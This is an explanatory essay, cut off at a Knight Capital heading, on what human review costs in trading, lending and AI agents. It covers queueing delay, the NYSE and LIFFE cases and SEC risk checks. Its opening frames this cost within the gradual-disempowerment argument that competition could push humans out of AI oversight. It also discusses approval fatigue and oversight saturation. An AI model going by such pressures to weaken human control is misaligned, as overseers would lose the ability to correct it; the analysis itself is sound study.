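# What human review costs in automated trading, lending, content moderation and AI agents

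## What a human decision point is and how its cost is measured

A human decision point is a step in a process at which a person must approve, reject or correct a decision before it takes effect. A bank's software may score a mortgage application in seconds, but the bank doesn't lend the money until an underwriter approves it. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, may stop and ask before it deletes a file. Firms keep these points because a law requires them or because the software still makes mistakes that a person would catch. In return, firms must pay reviewers and wait for their decisions, and they sometimes lose customers to competitors.

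Human checks remain common in AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter agents' work, cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

Whether such checks can last depends partly on their cost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without any sudden seizure of power by machines, because AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every social function, including decision-making. On this view, competition pushes people out of decisions because a firm that keeps them there faces a competitive penalty, meaning the profit or market share it loses to rivals that do not. An oversight-preserving AI, which declines to remove or bypass human control even when its user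 asks, would expose its users to the same penalty. Critics doubt that the pressure is so strong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition can favour harmful policies, but questions whether it would outweigh human wealth, formal human authority and AI that serves human interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but omit the resistance that loss would provoke. Much of this dispute is about the size of the penalty. A firm could probably absorb a penalty of half a per cent of revenue, or a legislature could impose it on every firm, but few firms would survive a penalty of thirty per cent for long. Assessing the argument therefore requires an estimate of the penalty, which has to start from what review costs in processes that already have it.

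### Four arrangements

People can control an automated process in at least four ways, which differ in what has to wait for whom.

The strictest kind of human decision point is approval before every action. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change. They compare the driver to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the driver's contribution. A compulsory signature is a gate in this sense even when signing has become routine. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

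In review of selected cases, most decisions go through automatically and a person reviews the rest. At a supermarket self-checkout, for example, shoppers pay unattended, but an attendant has to come over when someone scans a bottle of wine. Software can also select cases based on its own uncertainty. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tests a method in which a model produces a set of plausible answers and refers the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one answer.

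In after-the-fact review, a person checks a decision after it has taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The students have already received those answers, so the tutors can improve only later ones. Review is after the fact if the decision has already taken effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If a clerk checks a batch of decisions overnight and the firm releases them in the morning, Baum and Laux count that as a slower form of review before the fact.

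Finally, people can set limits in advance and leave a machine to enforce them. Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but someone can set the system's sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand. No individual case waits for a person, so the cost comes from the sound actions that a tight limit blocks and the bad ones that a loose limit lets through. Baum and Laux add that people must be able to inspect the results and revise the limit, because otherwise it is simply part of the machine's design.

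Only approval of every action and review of selected cases contain a human decision point in the strict sense. After-the-fact review and preset limits are substitutes for it and are usually quicker. The veto window, in which the machine acts unless a person objects within a set time, falls between the two groups. It resembles an approval rule, except that the process doesn't stop when the reviewer is away.

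Any cost comparison between review arrangements must also consider what each lets a person see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends a mixture of arrangements, with individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

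### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of review is its total cost before subtracting the benefits. It consists of labour, delay, lost throughput and lost customers.

Labour is reviewers' paid time, including time spent waiting for work. It depends on review coverage, the share of cases that a person examines. Small differences between systems can greatly change how much coverage they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more.

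The time a reviewer spends per case is an unreliable measure, though, because people can approve without reviewing. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, soundly approving an agent's action requires the reviewer to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goals and earlier actions. Users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. A firm that times its reviewers' clicks may therefore be measuring the cost of approvals given without proper checking. Proper checking may also become more expensive relative to automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a widening gap between the cost of automating a task, which computing power drives down, and the cost of verifying the result, which slow feedback and scarce expertise drive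 up. In the model, this gap gives firms an incentive to deploy work that nobody has verified.

Delay is the extra time that review adds between the start of a decision and the moment it takes effect. Its cost varies widely, since a few milliseconds can matter to a share trader while a mortgage applicant may not notice an hour. Lost throughput is the work that never gets finished because reviewers can handle fewer cases than the rest of the process. Lost customers are those who give up or go to a rival while waiting. These parts overlap, so a careless tally counts the same loss twice. If an applicant leaves after a week's wait, the lender has lost the profit on one loan and should not also count the value of the unfinished case.

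Net cost is gross cost minus the losses that review prevents. Suppose a firm spends $10,000, all four parts included, on reviewing 1,000 cases, and its reviewers stop 20 errors that would have cost $400 each. The net cost is $2,000. Had each error cost $600, the net cost would be minus $2,000, and the review would save the firm more than it spent. The firm can measure gross cost from payrolls and timestamps, but it has to estimate the prevented losses because they never happened. More review also does not prevent proportionally more losses. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) assume in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of human review, that each further minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last and that some errors may remain however long the checking lasts.

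### Why delay climbs near full capacity

Of the four parts, delay is the easiest to misjudge, because it does not rise in proportion to the workload. Take one reviewer who can handle ten cases a day on average. Cases arrive at random, and the time that each one needs also varies at random. For the simplest model of this kind, queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) gives the average time that a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision:

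mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are in cases per day, and the answer is in days.

| Arrivals per day | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time in the system | Mean number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The reviewer works at the same pace throughout but has less spare time as arrivals increase. A reviewer who is idle on Tuesday morning cannot use that time on the six cases that arrive together in the afternoon. Clearing that backlog before the next burst takes spare capacity, and a reviewer near full capacity has too little. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the average case takes a tenth of a day to review but waits 1.9 days first. With more than ten arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit. At eleven, it lengthens by about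 one case a day while that rate continues. In practice, customers would start to leave, which the formula doesn't account for, and the firm would lose business instead of building up longer delays.

A firm that reviews only selected cases sets the arrival rate itself. Suppose 100 applications come in daily and the reviewer can handle ten cases a day. If the software refers 8% of applications, the average referral takes half a day. If it refers 9.5%, the average is two days, four times as long. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* adds a penalty for time spent in the queue to the expected cost of each decision. When referrals exceed what the reviewers can handle, its system allows more errors and refers fewer cases. The firm can instead hire more reviewers. At 9.5 referrals a day, raising capacity from ten cases a day to twelve cuts the average from two days to 0.4, but the firm then pays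 for reviewers who are idle about a fifth of the time.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that a cap on review time per period keeps the reviewers' load bounded whatever arrives, which protects the quality of their attention. But if cases enter the queue faster than reviewers can clear them under the cap, the backlog grows without limit, and so does the delay for the people waiting.

Variation between cases makes matters worse. In the more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the mean wait before a reviewer picks up a case is a product of three terms:

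mean wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × mean handling time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of handling time divided by its mean. The simple queue above has c = 1. If every case took the same time, c would be zero and the wait would halve.

When AI drafts work for people to check, it can reduce the average human time per case and still make cases wait longer. Suppose three cases an hour reach a reviewer who needs exactly 15 minutes to do each by hand. The mean wait is 22.5 minutes. Now an AI system supplies drafts that take five minutes to check, but one draft in twenty hides an error that later takes the same person two hours to fix. Average human time per case falls from 15 minutes to 11, but the mean wait roughly doubles, to about 45 minutes, because the rare repairs delay every case queued behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence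 the variance wedge. The figures here are invented. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the effect from a model, so how often it occurs in real firms remains an open question.

They also derive that a rational reviewer examines fewer drafts, and examines them less thoroughly, when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one case delays all the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the psychology of fatigue and misplaced trust in machines, and uses the term oversight saturation for when agents produce more than people can properly review. This effect matters for every measurement of review. A short queue, for example, is weak evidence that review takes little effort, because the reviewers may have stopped reading the drafts.

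### What each kind of evidence can establish

Measuring what human review costs requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. The UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book*, uses the word counterfactual for the group or period that stands in for this missing case. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how well the stand-in matches it. Firms tend to send their hardest cases to people, so a plain comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases suffers from selection bias, which makes human review look slow and error-prone regardless of how well the reviewers perform.

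A randomised experiment assigns cases by chance, for example half of a lender's applications to a machine and half to an underwriter, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Any difference in results too large for chance to explain is then the effect of the assignment. The result applies to that firm in those months and may not hold at another firm, a question evaluators call external validity. When half of the applications skip the underwriter, the queue also shortens for the other half, so the experiment understates the delay that full review would cause. A trial inside one firm also cannot show how its rivals would respond.

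In a natural experiment, a rule or an event has already split the cases into groups for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. If a lender refers every application below a certain score to a person, the applicants just above and just below the line are nearly alike, and a jump in outcomes at the line is evidence of the review's effect. A law that takes effect in one region before another allows a similar comparison. The researcher must assume that the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes, and an estimate from applicants near the line is weak evidence about those far from it.

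A before-and-after comparison of a process shows reliably that something changed, but much less reliably why. The *Magenta Book* recommends this design only for local changes with a single purpose, in a stable setting with few or no other explanations for the result. A company that drops a review step in the same quarter as it adopts a better AI model does not meet those conditions.

Company telemetry, the record software keeps of its own use, gives exact counts over very large numbers of cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, for example, reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be right, but attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were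 harmless, and Anthropic believes most are. Someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many are approved to separate the two explanations. Anthropic also chose which figures to release, and it published them in a post about replacing manual approval as the default.

A regulator's forecast is an estimate, made before a rule takes effect, of how many firms the rule will bind and what each will spend. It can cover a whole industry, which experiments rarely do, and it may list each task the rule creates. The forecast reflects what officials expected under stated assumptions, so finding out what firms actually spent requires a later count of hours and money.

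## Stock exchange floors against electronic rivals

A share in IBM is the same wherever an investor buys it. An exchange that puts a person between buyer and seller therefore competes with fully computerized exchanges mainly on price and speed, and researchers can measure both. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the London derivatives exchange LIFFE kept people in that role after rivals had replaced them with computers, and both lost most of their market share. Several other things changed in the same years, so keeping people caused only part of the loss.

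### How an order passed through the floor

The NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, a dealer who ran the trading in it from a post on the floor. Orders arrived electronically or through floor brokers, who trade there for clients. As Hendershott and Moulton (2007) explain in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, the specialist had to execute each trade in the auction by hand. The specialist could then take one side of the trade, and floor brokers could join in, sometimes at a better price for the customer. Each of these trades therefore required a human decision, but the specialist's job was to find a price and a counterparty rather than to catch errors, so the floor is an imperfect comparison for people who check a machine's decisions.

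The exchange had offered automatic execution since 2000, but only for orders that named a price and covered at most 1,099 shares. Customers had to request it with a special code and then wait 30 seconds before using it again. By June 2006 specialists and floor brokers accounted for only about a fifth of NYSE volume, but orders for immediate execution still went to the auction by default.

The NYSE introduced the Hybrid Market in one group of stocks after another between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007. The exchange in effect moved from human approval of every trade to human handling of selected ones. Computers now executed orders of up to a million shares immediately, and a large order could run through several prices until it was full. Specialists could still trade, but mostly through their own algorithms. People continued to run the opening and closing auctions, and a manual auction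 replaced automatic execution if a stock's price left a preset range too quickly. Just after the introduction, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time.

Beunza and Millo (2015) defend this kind of design in *Blended Automation*, a qualitative study of the NYSE between 2003 and 2012. They argue that automation that preserves a market's social structure makes the market more resilient, and they base this on the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A single event is weak evidence, but studies of average trading costs would miss such a benefit because a safeguard against rare crises has little effect on ordinary days.

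### Faster trades at wider spreads

To separate the effect of Hybrid from market-wide changes, Hendershott and Moulton paired each of 500 NYSE stocks with a stock of similar price and total market value on Nasdaq, which was already electronic. They measured how the gap between the two stocks changed when the NYSE stock entered Hybrid.

Average execution time fell from about seven seconds to about two for the largest fifth of the stocks, and from 37 seconds to 16 for the smallest fifth. These averages include orders with a price limit. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, report that the time for market orders, which accept the best price available, fell from 10 seconds to less than one.

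Trading also became more expensive. The usual measure is the effective spread, which is twice the difference between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes. It approximates the cost of buying a share and immediately reselling it. Hendershott and Moulton found that, in all but the smallest fifth of the stocks, this cost rose by 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) relative to the Nasdaq pairs, from an earlier average of 5.56. Someone who bought and resold $10,000 of shares paid about 53 cents more. They found no reliable change for the smallest stocks.

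The relative increase over a full year was 0.67 basis points, so it was not just due to traders getting used to the system. NYSE spreads fell in absolute terms during that year, but Nasdaq spreads fell further. Comparing NYSE spreads only before and after the change would have made it look as if automation had made trading cheaper.

The proposed explanation for the wider spreads is adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more than you do. Suppose a dealer is willing to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01. The dealer earns one cent on an ordinary trade, measured from the $20.00 midpoint. But one customer in five has seen good news and buys just before the price rises to $20.05, which costs the dealer four cents. The other four customers' trades cover that loss, and the dealer breaks even. If one customer in four is informed, the dealer loses money at the same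 spread and must widen it from 2 cents to 2.5 to break even, so ordinary customers pay more to trade.

To look for this effect, Hendershott and Moulton split the effective spread into two parts:

effective spread = price impact + realised spread

Price impact measures how far the midpoint moves in the direction of the trade over the next five minutes, which is what the dealer loses to better-informed customers. The realised spread is what the dealer keeps. Before Hybrid, trades among people on the floor had a price impact about 0.9 basis points lower than purely electronic trades, but in the month afterwards it was about one basis point higher. Hendershott and Moulton take this as a sign that cooperation had broken down. On a floor where the same people meet daily, a broker who exploits private information at a colleague's expense can expect worse treatment next time, a risk the broker doesn't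 face when sending an anonymous electronic order.

Trades purely among floor participants made up less than 2% of volume. The price impact of purely electronic trades hardly changed in the first month, and most of the wider spread went to the traders posting quotes. Over the full year, the price impact of electronic trades rose by 0.77 basis points, which fits adverse selection.

Adverse selection also explains how prices can become more accurate while trading becomes more expensive. Informed traders push the price towards the value their information supports. If they can trade sooner and anonymously, the price gets there sooner, and those still quoting the old price lose money to them. Hendershott and Moulton's 2011 article reports that prices contained less noise after Hybrid, but the 2007 draft had found no such change. One test in the draft used the ratio of six times the variance of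 five-minute price changes to the variance of thirty-minute changes. The ratio is one if price changes are unpredictable, and higher if short-term movements partly reverse. It was 1.39 before Hybrid and 1.43 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for a gain in efficiency is therefore weaker than the evidence on speed and spreads, where both versions report the same results.

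It is also unclear how much of the higher costs resulted from people leaving the floor. The 2007 draft attributes these costs to reduced floor activity, using the introduction of Hybrid as the source of variation. That inference holds only if Hybrid affected spreads solely by reducing floor activity. But Hybrid also let large orders execute at several prices, which could have changed spreads even if floor activity had stayed the same.

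An earlier step in the NYSE's automation had the opposite effect. Until 2003, specialists posted the exchange's best quotes by hand. Hendershott found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* that when the exchange automated this task, spreads narrowed and adverse selection declined in large stocks. The effects may have differed because posting a quote that already follows from the order book takes little judgement, so a person doing it mainly adds delay. A specialist executing a trade could also decide whether to take part in it.

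Whether faster trading was worth the higher cost depends on the customer. An institution buying and selling many stocks at once may lose more from a ten-second wait than from a slightly wider spread. Hendershott and Moulton note that the speed may be worth nothing to a household buying a few hundred dollars of shares.

### Where the NYSE's business went

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US exchanges, reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the NYSE's share of trading volume in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, the NYSE's average execution time for small orders fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds.

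It is hard to blame the floor for the whole decline, because by October 2009 the NYSE had been executing most orders automatically for nearly three years, and its market share did not recover afterwards. ThinkAdvisor's *Market Structure Is the Topic for SEC Speech* (2010) reports that SEC chair Mary Schapiro put the share at about 26% in September 2010. The NYSE's own volume fell only slightly, from roughly 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion, while average daily volume in NYSE-listed stocks grew from 2.1 billion shares to 5.9 billion, with rivals capturing nearly all the growth. The estimates of the NYSE's own volume are approximate because they combine market shares for single months with volumes averaged over longer periods.

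Hendershott and Moulton cite a finding by Boehmer, Jennings and Wei that a trading venue receives more orders when its reported execution speed improves. Even 0.7 seconds may have been slow by 2009, when some exchanges published average response times below a millisecond. But at least three other changes were under way.

Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules adopted in 2005, changed which quotes were protected against trade-throughs. A trade-through occurs when one market executes an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. Earlier rules protected even manual quotes, so a fast market could not ignore a better price on the NYSE floor. The new regulation protected only quotes that a computer could reach automatically. The delay caused by human handling had been easier to sustain while competitors were legally required to respect the floor's manual quotes. The NYSE gave the rule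 as one of its reasons for introducing Hybrid, along with customers' wish for a choice between speed and the auction, and the expected growth in volume.

Fees changed too. Many exchanges paid a rebate to traders who posted quotes and charged those who traded against them a fee, legally capped at 0.3 cents a share. Some occasionally paid out more in rebates than they collected in fees. According to the SEC, rebates and fast systems supported a new kind of professional trading firm, which posts very large numbers of orders and cancels most of them. Rebates alone could not have won this business for a slow exchange, and a fast exchange would probably have won less of it without them.

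There were also more places to trade. In September 2009 two newer electronic competitors, BATS and Direct Edge, each handled nearly 10% of volume across all US-listed stocks, against 14.7% for the NYSE and 13.2% for NYSE Arca, its electronic sister exchange. Another quarter of the volume traded without publicly displayed quotes. Most of that was brokers filling customers' orders internally, and the rest went through dark pools, which institutions use to hide large orders from the market. Investors who chose dark pools for secrecy had a reason to trade away from the NYSE that was unrelated to the speed of its specialists.

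Nasdaq-listed stocks had traded on many automated venues for more than a decade, and no single exchange handled even a fifth of US volume in 2009. The NYSE would probably have lost much of its dominance once its stocks traded in the same way, even with the fastest computers in the market. The fall of 54 percentage points therefore combines the effects of human delay, the end of a legal protection, new pricing and more competitors. The SEC presents its figures only to illustrate how much the market had changed, and they cannot be used to separate these causes.

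### How LIFFE lost the Bund

The London case involves fewer competitors. In 1988, LIFFE launched a Bund future, a contract to buy or sell long-term German government bonds at an agreed price on a later date. Traders bought and sold it by open outcry, calling out bids and offers on a floor. Seventeen German banks founded a rival exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which was electronic from its opening in January 1990. The DTB introduced an almost identical contract on 23 November 1990.

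*Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010) uses both exchanges' records to trace what happened next. DTB's early volume was disappointing. In July 1991 its leading German member banks agreed to support the market by standing ready to buy and sell, and DTB's share reached almost 20% by mid-month. At the end of 1997 the two exchanges were level and fighting a price war. Soon afterwards the whole market moved to DTB, and in 1999 LIFFE abandoned open outcry for electronic trading.

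Trading on the floor cost more. An electronic trade needed one broker, who could talk to the client and enter the order. Open outcry also needed a second broker on the floor and manual processing afterwards. Over the decade, DTB charged an average of 0.52 Deutschmarks per contract and LIFFE 0.90, although DTB was initially more expensive. But the floor aggregated information better when prices were volatile, and it allowed more complex strategies.

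Traders prefer the market where other traders already are, because they can buy and sell there without moving the price much. This preference protected LIFFE for about seven years and then worked against it, so the decline was neither steady nor proportional to the disadvantage. US exchanges could divide the trading in a single stock because rules and computer links connected them. LIFFE and DTB used separate clearing houses, so traders couldn't offset a position on one against a position on the other, which gave them another reason to gather in one place. Someone who looked at the market shares in 1993 might have concluded that a trading floor could coexist with a cheaper electronic competitor.

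Cantillon and Yin doubt that technology alone decided the outcome. They modelled how 518 trading groups chose which exchange to join, and estimated that trading the Bund accounted for only 10 to 17% of the extra profit from membership. The exchanges' other products and services mattered more. DTB gained ground by attracting firms that had belonged to neither exchange, and backing from the German banks gave it enough initial volume to do so. Firms that belonged to both exchanges delayed LIFFE's defeat by a few years.

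*How and when do markets tip?*, an earlier version of the 2010 draft, attributed LIFFE's loss partly to the combination of DTB's electronic system and its access to traders across the European Union. Firms on LIFFE's floor needed staff in London, while a screen could be anywhere that regulators allowed. The 2010 draft, marked incomplete on its title page, finds that opening access to foreign traders had only a marginal effect on membership. Even with just two exchanges and ten years of records, it remains uncertain how much of the loss was due to the floor.

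### The floor closure of March 2020

By 2020 the NYSE was the only US stock exchange that still had human floor traders. It closed the floor on 23 March because of COVID-19, continued trading electronically, and partly reopened the floor on 26 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) reports that about 80% of volume was already electronic before the closure. The designated market makers, who had replaced the specialists, kept working remotely, but floor brokers could not execute trades. The closure therefore tested the value of the brokers and of meeting in person, while much human judgement stayed in the market.

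*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks before and after the closure, much as Hendershott and Moulton had done for Hybrid. Spreads widened and prices became less accurate. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6%. The researchers used two partial reopenings, which had different arrangements, to investigate the cause. They conclude that people who meet on the floor pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some latitude in handling an order.

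The NYSE's own researchers also found wider spreads, but they compared the month before the closure with the weeks after it, during a historic fall and rebound in share prices. The Nasdaq comparison is more convincing because the pandemic affected both exchanges, though it may not have affected their stocks equally.

Research on the closing auction, which sets each stock's official closing price at 4:00 pm, reached the opposite conclusion. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, explain that ordinary investors must submit their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers can enter, change or cancel special orders until ten seconds before the close. The exchange publishes a running estimate of the closing price but leaves these special orders out until 3:55. They make up about a third of the auction's volume, so the estimate other investors see is misleading until then.

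When the floor closed, the special orders stopped. Hu and Murphy found that the volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the estimated price at that time and the closing price shrank by about 31%. They measured these changes relative to Nasdaq. The improvements disappeared when the floor reopened, which makes the pandemic a less likely cause.

Both results can be true because they concern different parts of the day. A broker who handles a large order patiently at noon may improve prices for others, while the same broker's orders at 3:58 disrupt the auction. The results also rely on different measures. Removing late orders will almost automatically make early estimates more accurate, whether or not the final price improves. A better test is whether the closing price holds. Before the pandemic, about two-thirds of the price deviation at the NYSE close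 had reversed by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* links the stronger reversals to large last-minute imbalances and treats the floor closure as support for a causal explanation.

The difference in timing does not fully explain the disagreement. Roesch says in the University at Buffalo release that auction quality also worsened without the floor, which contradicts Hu and Murphy.

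Closing the floor removed both the brokers and their privileged deadline, so the auction results do not show that human judgement made prices worse. The NYSE could keep its brokers and give everyone the same deadline, but it would lose income. Hu and Murphy estimate that the special orders earned it $52 million to $101 million in fees in 2018.

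## Pre-trade risk checks and kill switches in high-speed trading

A specialist on an exchange floor could look at an order before executing it, but computerized markets move too fast for that. The SEC (2010), in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, reported that trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. A reviewer who took one second per order would need nearly 17 minutes to check 1,000 orders. People therefore control these programs mainly by setting limits in advance. Pre-trade risk checks automatically apply the limits to each order, and a kill switch stops a trading system and cancels its open orders if something goes wrong.

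### From the trading program to the exchange

Only brokers and dealers can be members of a US exchange, so a hedge fund's orders arrive there under its broker's identity. The broker is legally responsible for them. Before 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, which traders called naked access. The SEC cites an estimate that such orders made up 38% of daily US share volume. It ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a market. The rule also covers orders that brokers place for their own accounts.

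Suppose the fund's program sends an order for 500 shares to the broker's system. The system checks that the fund may trade this share and that the exchange has not halted trading in it. It also compares the order's price and size with preset ranges and looks for signs that it duplicates an earlier order. Finally, it adds the order's value to the fund's existing exposure and compares the total with the fund's credit limit. The system sends the order to the exchange if it passes every check and rejects it otherwise. If the order leads to a trade, the broker's surveillance staff receive a report immediately.

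Credit limits and price checks catch different mistakes. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would let the mistaken order through, but a price check would stop it.

People set the limits, and a tight limit can block sound orders. For example, a broker may divide a customer's $1 million credit limit equally among five exchanges. The customer can then place no more than $200,000 of orders on any one of them, even with nothing outstanding on the other four. The broker must also count orders when they enter the market, before they execute. This overstates the exposure of traders who cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets a broker discount unexecuted orders if it has a reasonable model of how many will execute.

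### How long the checks take

Traders wanted naked access partly because checks take time. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) says trading firms paid to place their computers next to an exchange's because every 100 miles of distance added about a millisecond.

The available figures for the delay these checks add are sellers' claims. In *Delaying The Inevitable*, published shortly before the rule's first deadline in July 2011, the trade publication A-Team Insight reported that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed their checks added two or three microseconds (millionths of a second). By the Chicago Fed's measure, that is like moving a computer 300 to 500 metres further from the exchange. Fixnetix, which sold specialised trading hardware, claimed to run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds, or a tenth of a microsecond. A-Team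 Insight gives no test conditions or independent measurements for either claim, and both are now 15 years old. The publication expected smaller firms to rely on outside suppliers whose checks would take a little longer.

### When a microsecond is worth money

Whether such a delay matters depends on how close the competition is. Suppose bad news cuts the value of a share from £10.00 to £9.90 while a dealer's offer to buy at £9.99 is still open on the exchange. Fast traders try to sell to the dealer at the old price while the dealer tries to cancel the offer. Only the first message to arrive succeeds. Profiting from an outdated quote in this way is called latency arbitrage.

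Ordinary market data record the winner of a race between high-speed traders but not the losers, so researchers can't tell whether a race took place. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* by using the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They had 2.2 billion messages covering FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

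Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each of the 100 largest stocks. Races most often lasted five to ten microseconds and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount a price can change, but they estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake across the world's stock markets. The estimate depends on how far apart two messages can be and still count as part of the same race. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a broker's summary of the study, gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for limits between 50 microseconds and three milliseconds.

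These figures allow a rough comparison with the delay from checks or human approval:

| Source of delay | Added time | Compared with a race of 5–10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest hardware check (seller's claim) | under 0.1 microseconds | at most 2% |
| Large banks' checks (sellers' claims) | 2–3 microseconds | 20–60% |
| A person who approves in one second | 1,000,000 microseconds | 100,000 to 200,000 times as long |

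The comparison assumes that a race's length is roughly the winner's lead over the nearest loser, that London's races in 2015 resemble those elsewhere and today, and that only one trader bears the delay. A trader who usually wins by five microseconds would still win by two after adding a three-microsecond check, but one who usually wins by two would start to lose. If every competitor adds the same three microseconds, the leads don't change. The disadvantage comes from having a slower check than rivals do, so a rule that applies to everyone removes most of it.

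A firm that depends on these races would lose all of its income from them if a human had to approve each order. Few firms are in that position, since the six most active firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses in London. A market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell, would also lose money, because others would trade against its outdated quotes while it waited for permission to cancel them. For a pension fund that buys shares over several hours, a delay of a few microseconds makes no practical difference, and even a one-second wait would seldom matter much.

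A trader's profit from speed is also a poor measure of its value to everyone else, because the winner's gain is largely someone else's loss. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage acts like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They estimate that market designs that eliminated it would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, the expense of trading without delay, by 17%. Delaying all orders equally would not achieve this, because the same race would take place a few microseconds later.

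Competition was already weakening controls before the SEC's rule. In February 2008 the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million when a trader made unauthorised trades out of hours. The Chicago Fed reports that the firm had removed trading limits to speed up its system. The SEC knew of brokers that refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and feared that competition would force them to offer it anyway. The 38% share suggests that a broker with checks could lose business to one without them, though it is an imprecise measure of this pressure because customers also used direct connections to keep their strategies secret and reduce fees. A firm with human decision points might face the same kind of competitive penalty.

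### The SEC's estimate of compliance costs

In its 2010 release, the SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers and dealers $114.4 million initially, or about $83,000 per firm, and $112.9 million a year afterwards, or about $82,000 per firm. Technology makes up somewhat more than half of each total, and legal and compliance work makes up the rest.

These averages combine very different firms. In the SEC's illustration, 5% of firms build a control system from scratch. This takes one and a half people three months and costs about $303,000 per firm, including new compliance procedures. The other 95% spend two weeks upgrading their existing systems, which costs about $72,000 each. Firms that wrote to the SEC expected to pay far more. One put the technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, another at more than $2 million. The SEC accepted that some firms would face costs that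 high but expected many more to spend very little, because most already had similar controls.

Human labour was a small part of the expected cost. The SEC estimated that each firm would spend 175 hours a year maintaining and reviewing the controls, including five hours for the chief executive, who must certify them annually. If a person instead spent one second approving each order, 175 hours would cover about ten and a half minutes of trading at 1,000 orders a second.

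The forecast leaves out costs that the SEC acknowledged but did not quantify, such as slower trading, lower volume and the possible disappearance of small brokers. Small firms had used naked access to match the speed of larger ones, and some told the SEC that their strategies would not work with any additional delay.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

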